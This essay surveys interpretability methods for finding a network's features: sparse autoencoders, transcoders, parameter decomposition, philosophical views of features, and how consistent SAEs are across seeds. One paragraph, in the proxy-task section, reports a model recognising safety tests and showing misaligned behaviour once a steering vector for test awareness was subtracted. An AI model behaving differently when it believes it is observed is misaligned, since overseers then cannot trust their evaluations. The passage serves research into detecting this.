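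Several people replied that researchers can expose unused structure by changing a candidate feature while the network runs and checking whether the output changes as expected. Whether this works depends a good deal on the intervention. Suppose a network computes x + y and all the data satisfy y = x². An SAE might have a latent for the stretch of curve around (2, 4). Adding (2, 4) to the activation raises the output by 6, so the latent passes a simple steering test even though the network makes no use of the curve. A better test moves the activation off the curve, for instance from (2, 4) to (2, 0). The output becomes 2, which is still x + y, so being on the curve made no difference. But only someone who already suspected that the curve was irrelevant would think of this test.

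The Apollo group gave a similar answer. Steering gives some evidence that a direction has effects, but researchers rarely know what the ideal behaviour after steering would be. A direction that is only close to one of the model's features will also have much the same effects as the feature itself.

### A curve in 500 pieces or in 100

In the second case, the curve now runs through a ten-dimensional space, and the network does use it but divides it differently from the SAE. An SAE with 500 latents assigns each latent a short segment of the curve. The network uses 100 directions, which divide most of the curve more coarsely than the SAE does and a few crucial stretches more finely.

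To put numbers on this, suppose that the crucial stretch is a tenth of the curve and takes up 60 of the network's directions. An SAE that spreads its latents evenly has 50 latents there, and 450 for the part where the network has 40 directions. Merging latents might repair the second part but can't repair the first. The group says that SAEs trained on the earliest residual stream of GPT-2 small do contain a family of latents for segments of a curve, which represents a token's position in the text. (One could also call the whole curve a single feature.)

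One critic saw an advantage in a decomposition that differs from the network's own, because it lets people study a computation at more than one level. If they want the network's own units, they can work them out from what later layers do. The Apollo group replied that the same is true of raw neurons. A layer's original coordinates contain everything in the activation, with no reconstruction error, and every feature direction is a combination of them. The purpose of a decomposition is to work out the network's units from later layers, so an SAE that still requires someone to do this afterward has not achieved that purpose.

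The critic replied that an SAE with a latent for red squares at least shows that the network represents red and square, which is hard to learn by examining neurons. On this view, interpretability is a kind of translation. I find this reply convincing for anyone who wants a vocabulary for a network's contents, but accepting it means giving up on learning from the latents alone how the network uses those contents. The critic was more worried that SAEs miss many of the concepts a network represents.

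### Separate and combined properties

In the third case, the coloured shapes, the network's later layers read colour and shape independently. An SAE with four latents will still learn the combinations of colour and shape, as the diagonal SAE does, because they give the sparser code.

The group doesn't claim that SAEs always learn combinations. Suppose there are two large families of properties, and a typical input has k properties from each. A code with a latent for each property has 2k active latents, while a code with a latent for each pair of properties, one from each family, has k². If k = 5, the first code has 10 active latents and the second has 25, so a well-trained SAE would keep the properties separate. The network might still compute with the pairs, perhaps because a later layer needs them. In both examples, the sparser code matches the model's features only if the model happens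 to use that code.

A commenter objected that the grid of colours and shapes is visible in the activations without any information about later layers. The group agreed, but replied that a grid can exist without the network using it. Another objection was that it doesn't matter which code the researcher has, because if the latents for red triangles and red squares have the same effect on a later neuron, one can conclude that the neuron responds to red. This works for any neuron that somebody checks, but it uses information from outside the layer, which the group says a decomposition needs.

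### Ten neurons that compute a square

The last case is an MLP that receives a number x and has to output roughly x². Its output is a weighted sum of ten neurons of the form ReLU(ax + b). The activation space has ten dimensions, but the rest of the network receives only the sum, so only the direction given by the output weights matters, and movement at right angles to it has no effect.

Three neurons are enough to try this out. For x between 0 and 3,

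x² ≈ ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2)

and the formula is exact at whole numbers. At x = 3 the activation is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The direction that matters is (1, 2, 2). If x is spread evenly over the range, the first direction PCA finds is about (1, 0.77, 0.28), which is 37 degrees away. The third neuron varies least, since it is silent for two thirds of the inputs, although no neuron has a larger output weight. An SAE has no reason to choose (1, 2, 2) either. As x grows, the activation moves along (1, 0, 0), then (1, 1, 0), then (1, 1, 1).

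Here anyone could read the useful directions off the output weights, so the group also described a layer where this is harder. Its 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, with ten neurons used for each, and write the results to a 10,000-dimensional residual stream. Each neuron helps compute about 20 functions, so the useful directions are no longer obvious from the weights. A latent found in this layer might look meaningful because it fires when a particular function is in use, but still be a by-product of the calculation.

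The critic thought these by-products were fairly harmless, because a handful of latents would fire whenever the network needed x², and one could look for x² itself later in the network. Someone else pointed out that the gradient of the output, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each neuron, is proportional to the direction that matters. In the three-neuron example, the gradient is (1, 2, 2) for every x, so PCA on gradients would find that direction immediately.

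The Apollo group agreed that none of its cases is conclusive. An SAE's latents might be a useful first step, and nobody knows how common such cases are in large models. But the best replies to these cases all use information about what happens outside the layer, and several training methods use it from the start.

### End-to-end SAEs

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, kept the usual encoder and decoder but changed the objective. During training, the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, the remaining layers process it with their weights frozen, and the loss compares the final outputs:

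loss = KL(ŷ, y) + φ (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

Here y is the model's original next-token distribution, ŷ is its distribution with the SAE in place, and the KL divergence measures how much they differ. The loss has no term for reconstructing the activation.

In the three-neuron example, with squared error on the output instead of KL, a single latent along (1, 2, 2) would be enough. At x = 3, it could replace the activation (3, 2, 1) with (1, 2, 2) without changing the output from 9. The sparsity penalty also favours this direction, because no other vector of the same length produces a larger output. However, the three neurons cannot produce the activation (1, 2, 2). The method finds the direction that matters for the output because it does not require the latent to describe the activations.

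Something similar happened in GPT-2 small. Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs that did about the same damage to the model's predictions:

| Objective | Active latents per token | Live latents | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

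The plain end-to-end SAE needed fewer than half as many active latents as the ordinary one, but it left the activations in later layers much further from their original values. The model could therefore have been computing the same output in a different way. To prevent this, the third objective adds the squared error at every later layer, which brought those activations about as close to their original values as the ordinary SAE did. Because fewer latents were needed, Braun and colleagues concluded that ordinary SAEs use latents to represent structure in the data that does little to explain the network's behaviour, which is the first of the Apollo cases in a real model.

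*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) suggests that the gap comes more from a small error than from a wrong set of latents. Karvonen trained SAEs in the ordinary way and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, a few per cent of a typical run. This removed 20 to 50 per cent of the extra prediction loss. On Gemma-2-2B it mostly matched or beat full end-to-end training on the same data, except at the sparsest setting. Even a rank-two adjustment to the finished SAE gave more than half of the benefit. The finetuned SAEs did better on some tests of how useful the latents are and worse on others, so matching the model's output more closely didn't reliably improve the latents.

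End-to-end training also leaves the third case unsolved. Both codes for the coloured shapes rebuild every activation exactly, so neither changes the network's output, and the sparsity penalty still favours the combinations.

### Transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, proposed using a transcoder as a wider, sparsely active stand-in for an MLP. Writing TC(h) for its prediction of the MLP's output, the objective in its simplest form is

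loss = ‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

A transcoder latent describes a step in the computation, whereas an SAE latent describes part of a state. The transcoder latent's encoder row reads from the MLP's input, and its decoder column writes part of the MLP's output. Researchers can therefore trace the influence of one latent on another without following the thousands of neurons in between.

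Transcoders seem to perform about as well as sparse autoencoders (SAEs), or better. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that transcoders with an added linear path from input to output gave a better trade-off than SAEs between interpretable latents and damage to the model. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared the two on FLUX.1, an image generator, where the only difference was that the transcoders received the MLP's input and the SAEs received its output. In all six configurations, the transcoders were as good as the SAEs or slightly better.

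It is less clear that the latents correspond to the MLP's own steps. A commenter on the Apollo argument imagined an MLP that only rotates a plane in which the data lie on a curve. A transcoder would cut the curve into pieces, although the MLP applies the same rotation to every point, and the Apollo group agreed that ordinary transcoders have this problem. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers describe a layer that computes absolute values exactly, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for each coordinate. An input with ten nonzero coordinates needs ten active latents in a faithful transcoder, one for each. If that input occurs repeatedly in the training data, a transcoder can produce the right output with fewer active latents by memorising the whole answer in a single latent, instead of computing it as the layer does.

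The most direct test on language models is *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026), which examined 13 public transcoders and found that many latents are near copies of single neurons, with read and write directions that closely match the neuron's. In late layers of the Gemma models, these copies made up 6 to 37 per cent of the dictionary but over half of all latent activity.

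Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared Jacobians, which show how each output number responds to a small change in each input number. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3 against the real MLP. The near copies alone also scored about 0.3, while all the other latents together scored about 0.05. This suggests that individual neurons already contained most of what the transcoder had captured of the layer's local computation. The other latents responded to things that neurons don't single out. When the researchers looked for the latent that best detected a particular two-word phrase, its strongest example contained the phrase 76 per cent of the time, compared with almost never for neurons. It is uncertain whether the model uses these finer distinctions.

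Cross-layer transcoders extend the idea to the whole depth of a model. A latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

ŷₗ = W₁→ₗ z₁ + W₂→ₗ z₂ + … + Wₗ→ₗ zₗ

where zₖ is the code at layer k. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained one on Qwen3-8B, allowing 360 active latents per token to be shared freely among 36 layers. Training put 12 to 14 of them in most of the middle layers and about one in the last. The result was better than with a fixed ten per layer, but it still left 27 per cent of the variance of the MLP outputs unexplained.

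Letting latents write to later layers can also make a transcoder misrepresent how the model computes. Suppose A causes B in the next layer and B causes C in the layer after that. A cross-layer transcoder can drop the latents for B and C and have A's latent write both results. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrated this in a small logical network with a known mechanism, and found that common sparsity penalties encourage it. So a short causal graph is good evidence about the model only if the method couldn't have shortened it by skipping steps.

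### Decomposing the weights

The weights determine what the network does to an activation, so another approach is to decompose them directly. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method of this kind, which looks for a short description of the mechanisms used on each input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needs less compute and is less sensitive to its settings. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a later version to a complete small language model.

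The 2026 method writes each weight matrix approximately as a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Part c takes the inner product of the incoming activation with v_c and outputs u_c scaled by the result. A second network estimates how important each part is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training runs the model with each part multiplied by a number between its importance and 1, so a part with importance 1 stays fully on, while a part with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. The loss penalises changes in the model's output, high total importance, parts that are important too often, and any difference between W and the sum of the parts.

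The output must stay right however the unimportant parts are mixed in. Otherwise, one could cheat by making a separate part to reproduce the right output for each training input and calling all the others unimportant. This works when the others are off but fails when some are partly on. Training therefore tries random mixtures and also searches for the most damaging ones.

The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available parts stayed in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token. In further runs with between half and four times as many parts available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of live transcoder latents grew roughly in line with dictionary size. This is perhaps the strongest evidence for weight decomposition, since a method that counts the model's own parts should stop finding more once it has found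 them all.

The parts are also useful in attention layers, which have been difficult for SAEs and transcoders. One pair of parts implements attention to recent tokens across several heads, and removing the pair's contribution destroys that attention.

The description is still rough. With only the important parts switched on, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12 per cent of its original training. When the search for damaging mixtures ran longer than it had in training, it found some that ruined the output, so parts marked unimportant can matter in combination. The description's sparsity advantage over transcoders disappeared when the transcoders were trained on matching objectives, although they adapted less well when the objective changed.

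This method can also fail on the coloured shapes. Suppose the next weight matrix is the identity matrix, which passes colour and shape on to two separate neurons. It can be split into a part that reads (1, 0) and a part that reads (0, 1), and then every picture needs both. It can also be split into parts that read (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and then every picture needs only one, because the other reads zero. The method's criteria favour the second split, in which red triangles and blue squares share a part. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed some parts that served two unrelated computations, one for positive readings and one for negative.

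They also want an interpretability method to find a short description of the computation. SAEs are optimised for a short description of the activations, and their own method for a short description of the weights in use, which they regard as only a proxy for the computation. Their goal is close to the Apollo group's second definition, but nobody yet has a general measure of a computation's complexity that a method could minimise.

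### The definition in the November 2026 survey

The definition that Barez and colleagues use requires a structure in activation space both to predict a concept and to matter causally to it. In the three-neuron example, the inner product of the activation with (2, −1, 0) rises steadily with x, so it predicts x² well. But the direction (2, −1, 0) is at right angles to (1, 2, 2), so moving the activation along it leaves the output unchanged. The causal condition therefore correctly excludes this direction.

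PCA's first direction, (1, 0.77, 0.28), meets the definition because it also predicts x² well, and adding it to the activation raises the output by about 3.1. Many other directions that lean towards (1, 2, 2) meet it too, as can both ways of dividing up the coloured shapes. The definition rules out structure that has no effect on behaviour, but it doesn't pick out one set of features. Barez and colleagues accept this, noting that a direction that makes a language model refuse or comply needn't be the only way the model represents refusal, or a complete one.

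The Apollo group's definition requires more, because it judges a whole set of features by how simple the set makes the model's causal graph. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength. Claims that a probe can support, such as that the activations contain a property, are near the bottom, and accounts of how the network computes its output are at the top. The survey's definition also requires an intervention, which researchers can already do for one concept at a time. The Apollo definition is at the top of the ranking, and applying it to a single feature would require a good account of the rest of the network.

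## The view that the right features depend on the purpose

Some researchers think a layer can have several correct descriptions at different levels of detail, and that which of them should be called "features" depends on what the description is for. They doubt the assumption in the Apollo group's definition that one decomposition of a network is better than all the others.

Part of their case is that researchers already use at least three definitions of a feature. Many define features as the basic variables of the algorithm that the network runs, and compare their work to recovering a program's source code from machine code. In practice, they usually apply a looser definition, in which a feature is a noticeable property of the input whose representation they can change with a sensible effect on the network's behaviour. Theorists often need neither definition because they assume the features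 from the start. Elhage and colleagues, for example, gave their toy networks the list of feature values as input.

The first definition works only if the network runs one reasonably clean algorithm and people can find it. So far, the convincing cases seem to come from small networks trained on mathematical tasks.

### From single inputs to the steps of an algorithm

Suppose someone tests the coloured-shapes network on twenty pictures, five of each kind. Three descriptions predict its behaviour on these pictures, and they range from memorised single inputs to the steps of the computation. The longest lists all twenty pictures with their outputs. The network treats pictures of the same kind alike, so a shorter description gives one output for each of the four kinds. The shortest describes the computation with two variables, colour and shape. If the next layer reads them separately, these are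 the network's own variables.

An SAE may move towards the memorising end as it gets wider. The toy activations lie exactly in a plane, but in a bigger network other properties would push them out of it. Suppose the layer has a third output that is 0.3 for red triangles and blue squares and −0.3 for the other two kinds. Directions for colour and shape alone miss this output and leave a squared error of 0.09 per picture. Four directions, one pointing at each of the four activations, leave no error. If pictures of the same kind also differ slightly, an SAE with twenty latents can remove the remaining error by giving every picture its own latent.

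Some of the information stored in a network may have no description shorter than a list of individual facts. A celebrity's date of birth, for example, doesn't follow from anything else, so a feature for that one fact could be the right level of detail.

### Three explanations of one MLP

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies small transformers trained on this task and reports that the algorithm, which turns addition into rotation, has been "fully" worked out. On a clock face, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The angles add up to 420 degrees, the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

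The network they studied most closely adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 113 and, according to the summary in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), uses five circles. On one circle, adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113 of a full turn, and the other circles have different step sizes. For every possible answer c, the network computes the cosine of the angle between a + b and c on each circle, adds the five cosines and picks the c with the highest total. The right answer has a cosine of 1 on every circle, while a wrong answer may come close to 1 on one circle but will fall short on others.

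Rotation requires multiplication, because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, but an MLP's neurons only add up their inputs and apply ReLU. Nanda and colleagues ran every possible input through the MLP, 12,769 pairs of numbers, and found that products of sines and cosines explained its output well. They didn't explain how the neurons produced these products.

One of the researchers later guessed that the MLP used the identity

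xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

For x = 3 and y = 1, this gives 16/4 − 4/4 = 3. ReLU neurons can approximate a square with straight line segments, as in the Apollo group's example, so this was a plausible way for the neurons to multiply.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, arrived at a third explanation. They studied a variant of the network that averages the positions of the two numbers before the MLP. The average of 9 and 5 on the clock face lies in the direction of 210 degrees, halfway between them, and the MLP then has to double this angle to get 420. Writing s for the halfway angle and t for the angle of a candidate answer, Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral over a full turn:

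∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t)

Each neuron has its own value of φ, which sets the angle it responds to, and its output weights follow an angle twice as large. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to a sum that approximates the area under the curve. With twelve neurons at evenly spaced angles, the total for the right answer would be between about 0.64 and 0.72, compared with an exact value of 0.67. The network that Yip and colleagues examined in detail had 512 neurons shared among four circles, and its error was 3 to 5 per cent. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, and in those 100 the sum was within a tenth of the integral for 82 per cent of the circles.

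The outputs alone would have suggested the wrong mechanism. The rotation formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, and the averaging formula explained only 86 per cent, although the network mainly averages. Averaging fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, like 9 and 3, because their average is at the centre and has no direction. The neurons also carry a weaker signal at twice the main frequency, which covers these cases and makes the final scores look like those of a network that rotates.

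*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) revises the account further, describing rotation and averaging as two ways to carry out one abstract algorithm. In this algorithm, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of nearby candidates, and the right answer is the number that all the sets share. The paper compares this to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of links, which remains the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the data in a queue or a linked list.

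Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, examined two networks that earlier researchers had published as examples of rotation and averaging. The inputs to the MLP's neurons formed nearly the same disc in both. They concluded that the rotation circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". A year earlier, *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* had reported that the rotation account of the original network satisfied a set of axioms in tests.

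Some of this disagreement is about how much detail an explanation should have. "The MLP multiplies" and "the MLP approximates an integral" can both be true, because the first gives the result and the second gives the method. But measurements can show whether the network has already added the angles before the MLP or has only averaged two positions, because the two accounts predict different activations. The level of description may depend on the purpose, but a description at a given level can still be wrong.

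### Why a list of cases can be enough

Software testers often divide a program's possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, and try a few from each group. Interpretability researchers can do the same. If the activations of the coloured-shapes network differ a lot between the four kinds of picture and very little within each kind, someone who wants to know whether a small smudge can fool the network has four cases to check rather than twenty. The network has no variable for "red triangle", but that doesn't matter for this purpose.

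A list of cases is less useful for predicting what happens on new kinds of input. A list made from a picture book without blue squares would have no entry for them, but someone who had found the variables for colour and shape could still predict that a blue square's activation would be (−1, −1).

For someone who only wants to know whether the modular-addition networks add correctly, the best evidence is a check of every input. Yip and colleagues worked modulo 59, so there are only 3,481 pairs to run. They nevertheless regard such a check as providing no understanding, because they measure understanding by how little computation it takes to verify what the network does. Their integral gives a guarantee that covers every input, using computation that grows only linearly with the number of parameters. The guarantee is loose, since it limits the error only to 48 to 70 per cent, more than ten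 times the actual error. A language model has far too many possible prompts to check individually, which is the main reason to want the more compact explanation.

### Structure, usefulness and meaning

Several older philosophical views support the idea that features depend on the purpose, and *Position*, the February 2026 paper on causal claims, applies them to interpretability. Structuralists hold that science gives us knowledge of relations rather than of things in themselves. The mathematician Henri Poincaré argued in 1905 that new theories may replace the objects older ones postulated, but that some of the relations in the older equations survive. *Position* treats a model's latent variables as "coordinates" in this spirit. Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same plane, so it would be odd to ask which are the plane's real coordinates.

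Whether two systems count as having the same structure depends on what people can do to them. The paper's example is a pair of iron filings, one magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, the activations of the coloured-shapes layer are the same whether the next layer has a neuron for red or one for red triangles. Changing the activation from (1, 1) to (1, −1) shows which neuron the next layer has, because a neuron for red still outputs 1, while one for red triangles drops to 0.

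A structuralist can therefore say that some descriptions are equivalent for one task but not for another. *Position* gives examples. A linear classifier needs the activations only up to an invertible linear change, so a probe for red works just as well if someone rotates the layer. Steering may need only the subspace for a group of related concepts. Editing a single piece of knowledge needs the individual variables, because an edit along a mixture of colour and shape would change both.

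Constructive empiricism, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1980, is less demanding. It holds that a good theory has to get the observations right, and that people can accept it without believing what it says about unobservable things. On this view, an SAE would be good if its latents help to predict and control a model, whether or not anything in the model corresponds to them. But showing that a latent is useful would not justify writing that the model "has" the concept. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, *Position* found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, though it attributes this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to the findings.

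Philosophers of language also ask whether a latent can mean something by itself. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, from March 2026, considers the idea that a word's meaning in a language model is a sum of features, so that "king" might consist of masculine, royal and leader. One argument for this is that an SAE rebuilds activations by adding up its units, so the units must be parts of what the activations mean. The paper counters this argument with an analogy. Suppose someone printed each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut every sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be interchangeable, and a lot of words could be rebuilt from them, but the columns would reflect how the words were printed and have nothing to do with what they mean.

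The analogy shows that good reconstruction isn't enough, but it doesn't show that latents are like strips of paper. People can often say what a latent responds to, and the paper accepts this as the best evidence for the other side. It then looks at real units from Bricken and colleagues' SAE, four of which were noticeably active for the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. One responded to forms of "grow", and the others to "-ing" endings, words that lead up to "I" or "me", and verbs about the body. The first had nearly all of the word's meaning.

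Researchers usually train a flat dictionary and label each unit separately, which suggests that each unit has its meaning independently of the rest. Philosophers call this view atomism. The paper prefers holism, the view that words get their meaning from their relations to other words, and it treats SAE features as further members of the same network of similarities. This requires the features to be countable, although directions in activation space are continuous. The paper responds that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between the one for salt and the one for air conditioning. That is plausible for salt, but less so for properties that come in degrees, and the paper allows that the space may be only partly discrete.

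### Success on a task as the test

If features are instruments, researchers could ask which ones work instead of arguing about which ones are real. *Position* attributes a view of this kind to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which announced a change of direction in December 2025. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing a "proxy task", an objective test that can be run on today's models and that tracks progress towards a more distant goal. Success on a good proxy task would make the researchers believe they had come closer to that goal.

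The team's experience with SAEs was one reason for the change. It had spent much of 2024 on them and had judged them mainly by the balance between sparsity and reconstruction error. The team later found these numbers hard to interpret, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. It learned more from testing SAEs on tasks. The team had predicted that a probe built on a few latents would work better on unfamiliar data than other probes, but this was mostly false. SAEs did help people discover things they hadn't been looking for, such as a model's representations of whether it knows facts about a given person or thing.

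*Position* objects that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out other explanations that would pass the same test but fail later. In the coloured-shapes example, suppose a picture book contains only red triangles and blue squares, with activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A detector for red can read the first coordinate, the second or their sum. All three score perfectly on the book, so the scores don't show which coordinate carries colour. On a red square, (1, −1), the first detector is still right, but the second classifies it as blue and the third gives 0. *Position* explains the disappointing results of SAE probes in the same way, arguing that the training data didn't determine which features should carry over to new data.

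The DeepMind post is less purely pragmatic than this debate suggests. It warns that researchers can optimise too hard for a proxy and end up with, for example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. It advises them to ask what would happen on a different distribution of data. It also accepts making correct predictions from a hypothesis about a model's internals as a proxy task, so a proxy task can measure understanding.

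Its main example still shows why the objection matters. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. This may have revealed how the model would behave outside a test. But the vector might also have contained something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it caused the bad behaviour. The DeepMind team mentions this second explanation but doesn't think it is correct. Researchers could test this by subtracting the vector in situations the model already takes to be real, where only the second explanation predicts more bad behaviour.

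The objection is right about what a task can prove. It also improves on the general advice to try other data by specifying cases where the rival explanations disagree. This is less helpful when nobody has thought of the rival explanation. *Position* also acknowledges that the strongest guarantees it discusses are "exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice", so researchers will often have to rely on tasks anyway.

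### What is left of "feature space"

On this view, a layer doesn't have a feature space until somebody chooses a list of properties, and the choice depends on the purpose. Besides the spaces for colour and shape and for their four combinations, the twenty pictures allow a space with twenty dimensions, one for each picture. The number of dimensions in the layer's feature space would then depend on the purpose, just as the number of regions in a country depends on whether the map is for elections or weather forecasts.

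The choice of features also changes distances. With colour and shape as coordinates, a red triangle is 2 units from a red square and 2.83 from a blue square. If each kind of picture instead has its own coordinate, set to 1 for that kind and 0 for the rest, any two kinds are 1.41 units apart. A holist who wants to read meaning from a network of similarities would get a different network from each list of features. Someone who publishes a map of a model's feature space has therefore made a decision about what counts as similar, and should say what the map is for.

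## Whether separately trained autoencoders find the same features

If a network has one correct set of features and SAEs find it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same latents, apart from trivial differences such as their order. Researchers test this by retraining SAEs with a new random seed, different data or a larger dictionary. They report agreement ranging from about 2 to 80 per cent, partly because they use different criteria to decide whether two latents match.

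### What sparsity has to settle

Leaving out the bias, an SAE rebuilds an activation as ĥ = W_dec z. Take any invertible matrix M with n rows and n columns, and define a second code and decoder by

z′ = Mz and W′ = W_dec M⁻¹

Then W′z′ = W_dec M⁻¹Mz = W_dec z. The reconstruction is the same for every input, so the two decoders fit any amount of data equally well. Joshi and colleagues cite proofs that unsupervised methods cannot recover hidden variables without an added assumption, which for SAEs is sparsity.

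Sparsity rules out most choices of M. If M rotates the first two entries of the code by 45 degrees, the code (3, 0) becomes (2.12, 2.12), which has two active latents instead of one. More generally, a code is k-sparse if at most k of its n entries are nonzero. Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that, for k smaller than n, the only invertible matrices that keep every k-sparse code k-sparse are those that reorder and rescale the entries, where a negative scale flips the sign. If an SAE has nonnegative codes and decoder columns of length 1, the sign and scale are fixed, so only the order can vary.

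When n is larger than d, different codes can give the same activation, so a rival dictionary doesn't have to be a remixing of this kind. Hillar and Sommer therefore also require the spark condition, under which no two different k-sparse codes give the same activation. The axis dictionary for the coloured shapes fails this condition at k = 2, since red plus blue and triangle plus square both give (0, 0). If the true dictionary meets the condition and the data contain enough combinations of active entries, any other dictionary of the same size that fits the data exactly with k-sparse codes is the same up to order, sign and scale.

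When k = 1, every activation is a multiple of a single dictionary direction, so the data lie on m lines through the origin. Any other dictionary with m columns and one active entry per input must have a column along each line, which accounts for all m of its columns.

For larger k, Hillar and Sommer's guarantee for random data requires k + 1 samples from every possible set of k active entries. With 16 directions and k = 3, that is 2,240 samples. With 16,384 directions and k = 64, an ordinary size for an SAE, the number has more than 180 digits. Fewer samples may well be enough. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) shows that about n log n samples suffice for n directions when the dictionary is a basis and the codes are random. But real text doesn't combine its topics at random, and SAEs don't fit activations exactly.

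Results about SAEs themselves require similar conditions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features are identifiable even if their number is unknown, provided that each input has few of them and their directions are nearly perpendicular. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full and unique recovery in the limit where almost every input has at most one feature.

Two SAEs with identical dictionaries can still assign different codes to the same activation. Suppose both have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) and may use two latents per input. One can code the activation (1, 1) as (1, 1, 0, 0) and the other as (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71), and both reconstructions are exact apart from rounding. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that codes can differ in this way even when the dictionary is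 perfectly stable. To prevent this, they require a code and its reconstruction to have nearly the same length, for any code that uses only latents active on either of two inputs in the data. The code (1, 1, −1.4, 0) is far from meeting this requirement, because its length is about 2 while its reconstruction, about (0.16, −0.12), has length 0.2.

Separately trained SAEs may learn different features because the loss has several equally good minima, or because it has a single best minimum that training doesn't reach. The theorem in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) guarantees matching dictionaries only if the best solution is unique and the optimiser finds it.

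### The same data with another random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the initial weights. Because latents have no natural order, the researchers matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder columns, and counted a latent as shared if both runs paired it with the same latent and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. On an MLP of the small model Pythia-160M, 42 per cent of latents were shared. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs.

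Some of these unmatched latents were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Someone who had trained only the other SAE would not have found it.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Position*, a 2025 paper that urges researchers to make consistency a standard test. They reported the average cosine after matching instead of the share above a threshold, and they chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest entries of each code, scored 0.80. Random directions in a space of that size would score roughly 0.15.

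| Study | Activations | Latents | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth MLP | 32,768 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% of latents |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, one MLP | about 131,000 | As above | 30% of latents |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream, layer 8 | 16,384 | Average decoder cosine after one-to-one matching | 0.80 |
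| Nelson and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 12 | 4,096 | Average decoder cosine after one-to-one matching | 0.81 |
| Nelson and colleagues | As above | 4,096 | Latents active in both SAEs, as a share of those active in either | 40% |

The last two rows come from the same TopK SAEs. With 40 latents active per token, an overlap of 40 per cent means that the two SAEs share about 23 active latents. Their codes therefore differ more than one might expect from the average cosine of 0.81.

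A cosine of 0.7 is also a loose standard, since it allows directions to be 45 degrees apart. In the coloured-shapes layer, the directions for "red" and "red triangle" have a cosine of 0.707. Paulo and Belrose's rule could pair red with red triangle, triangle with blue triangle, blue with blue square and square with red square, so that the axis SAE and the diagonal SAE would count as sharing all their latents. In any number of dimensions, a feature has the same cosine of 0.707 with its combination with one other, equally strong feature at right angles to it.

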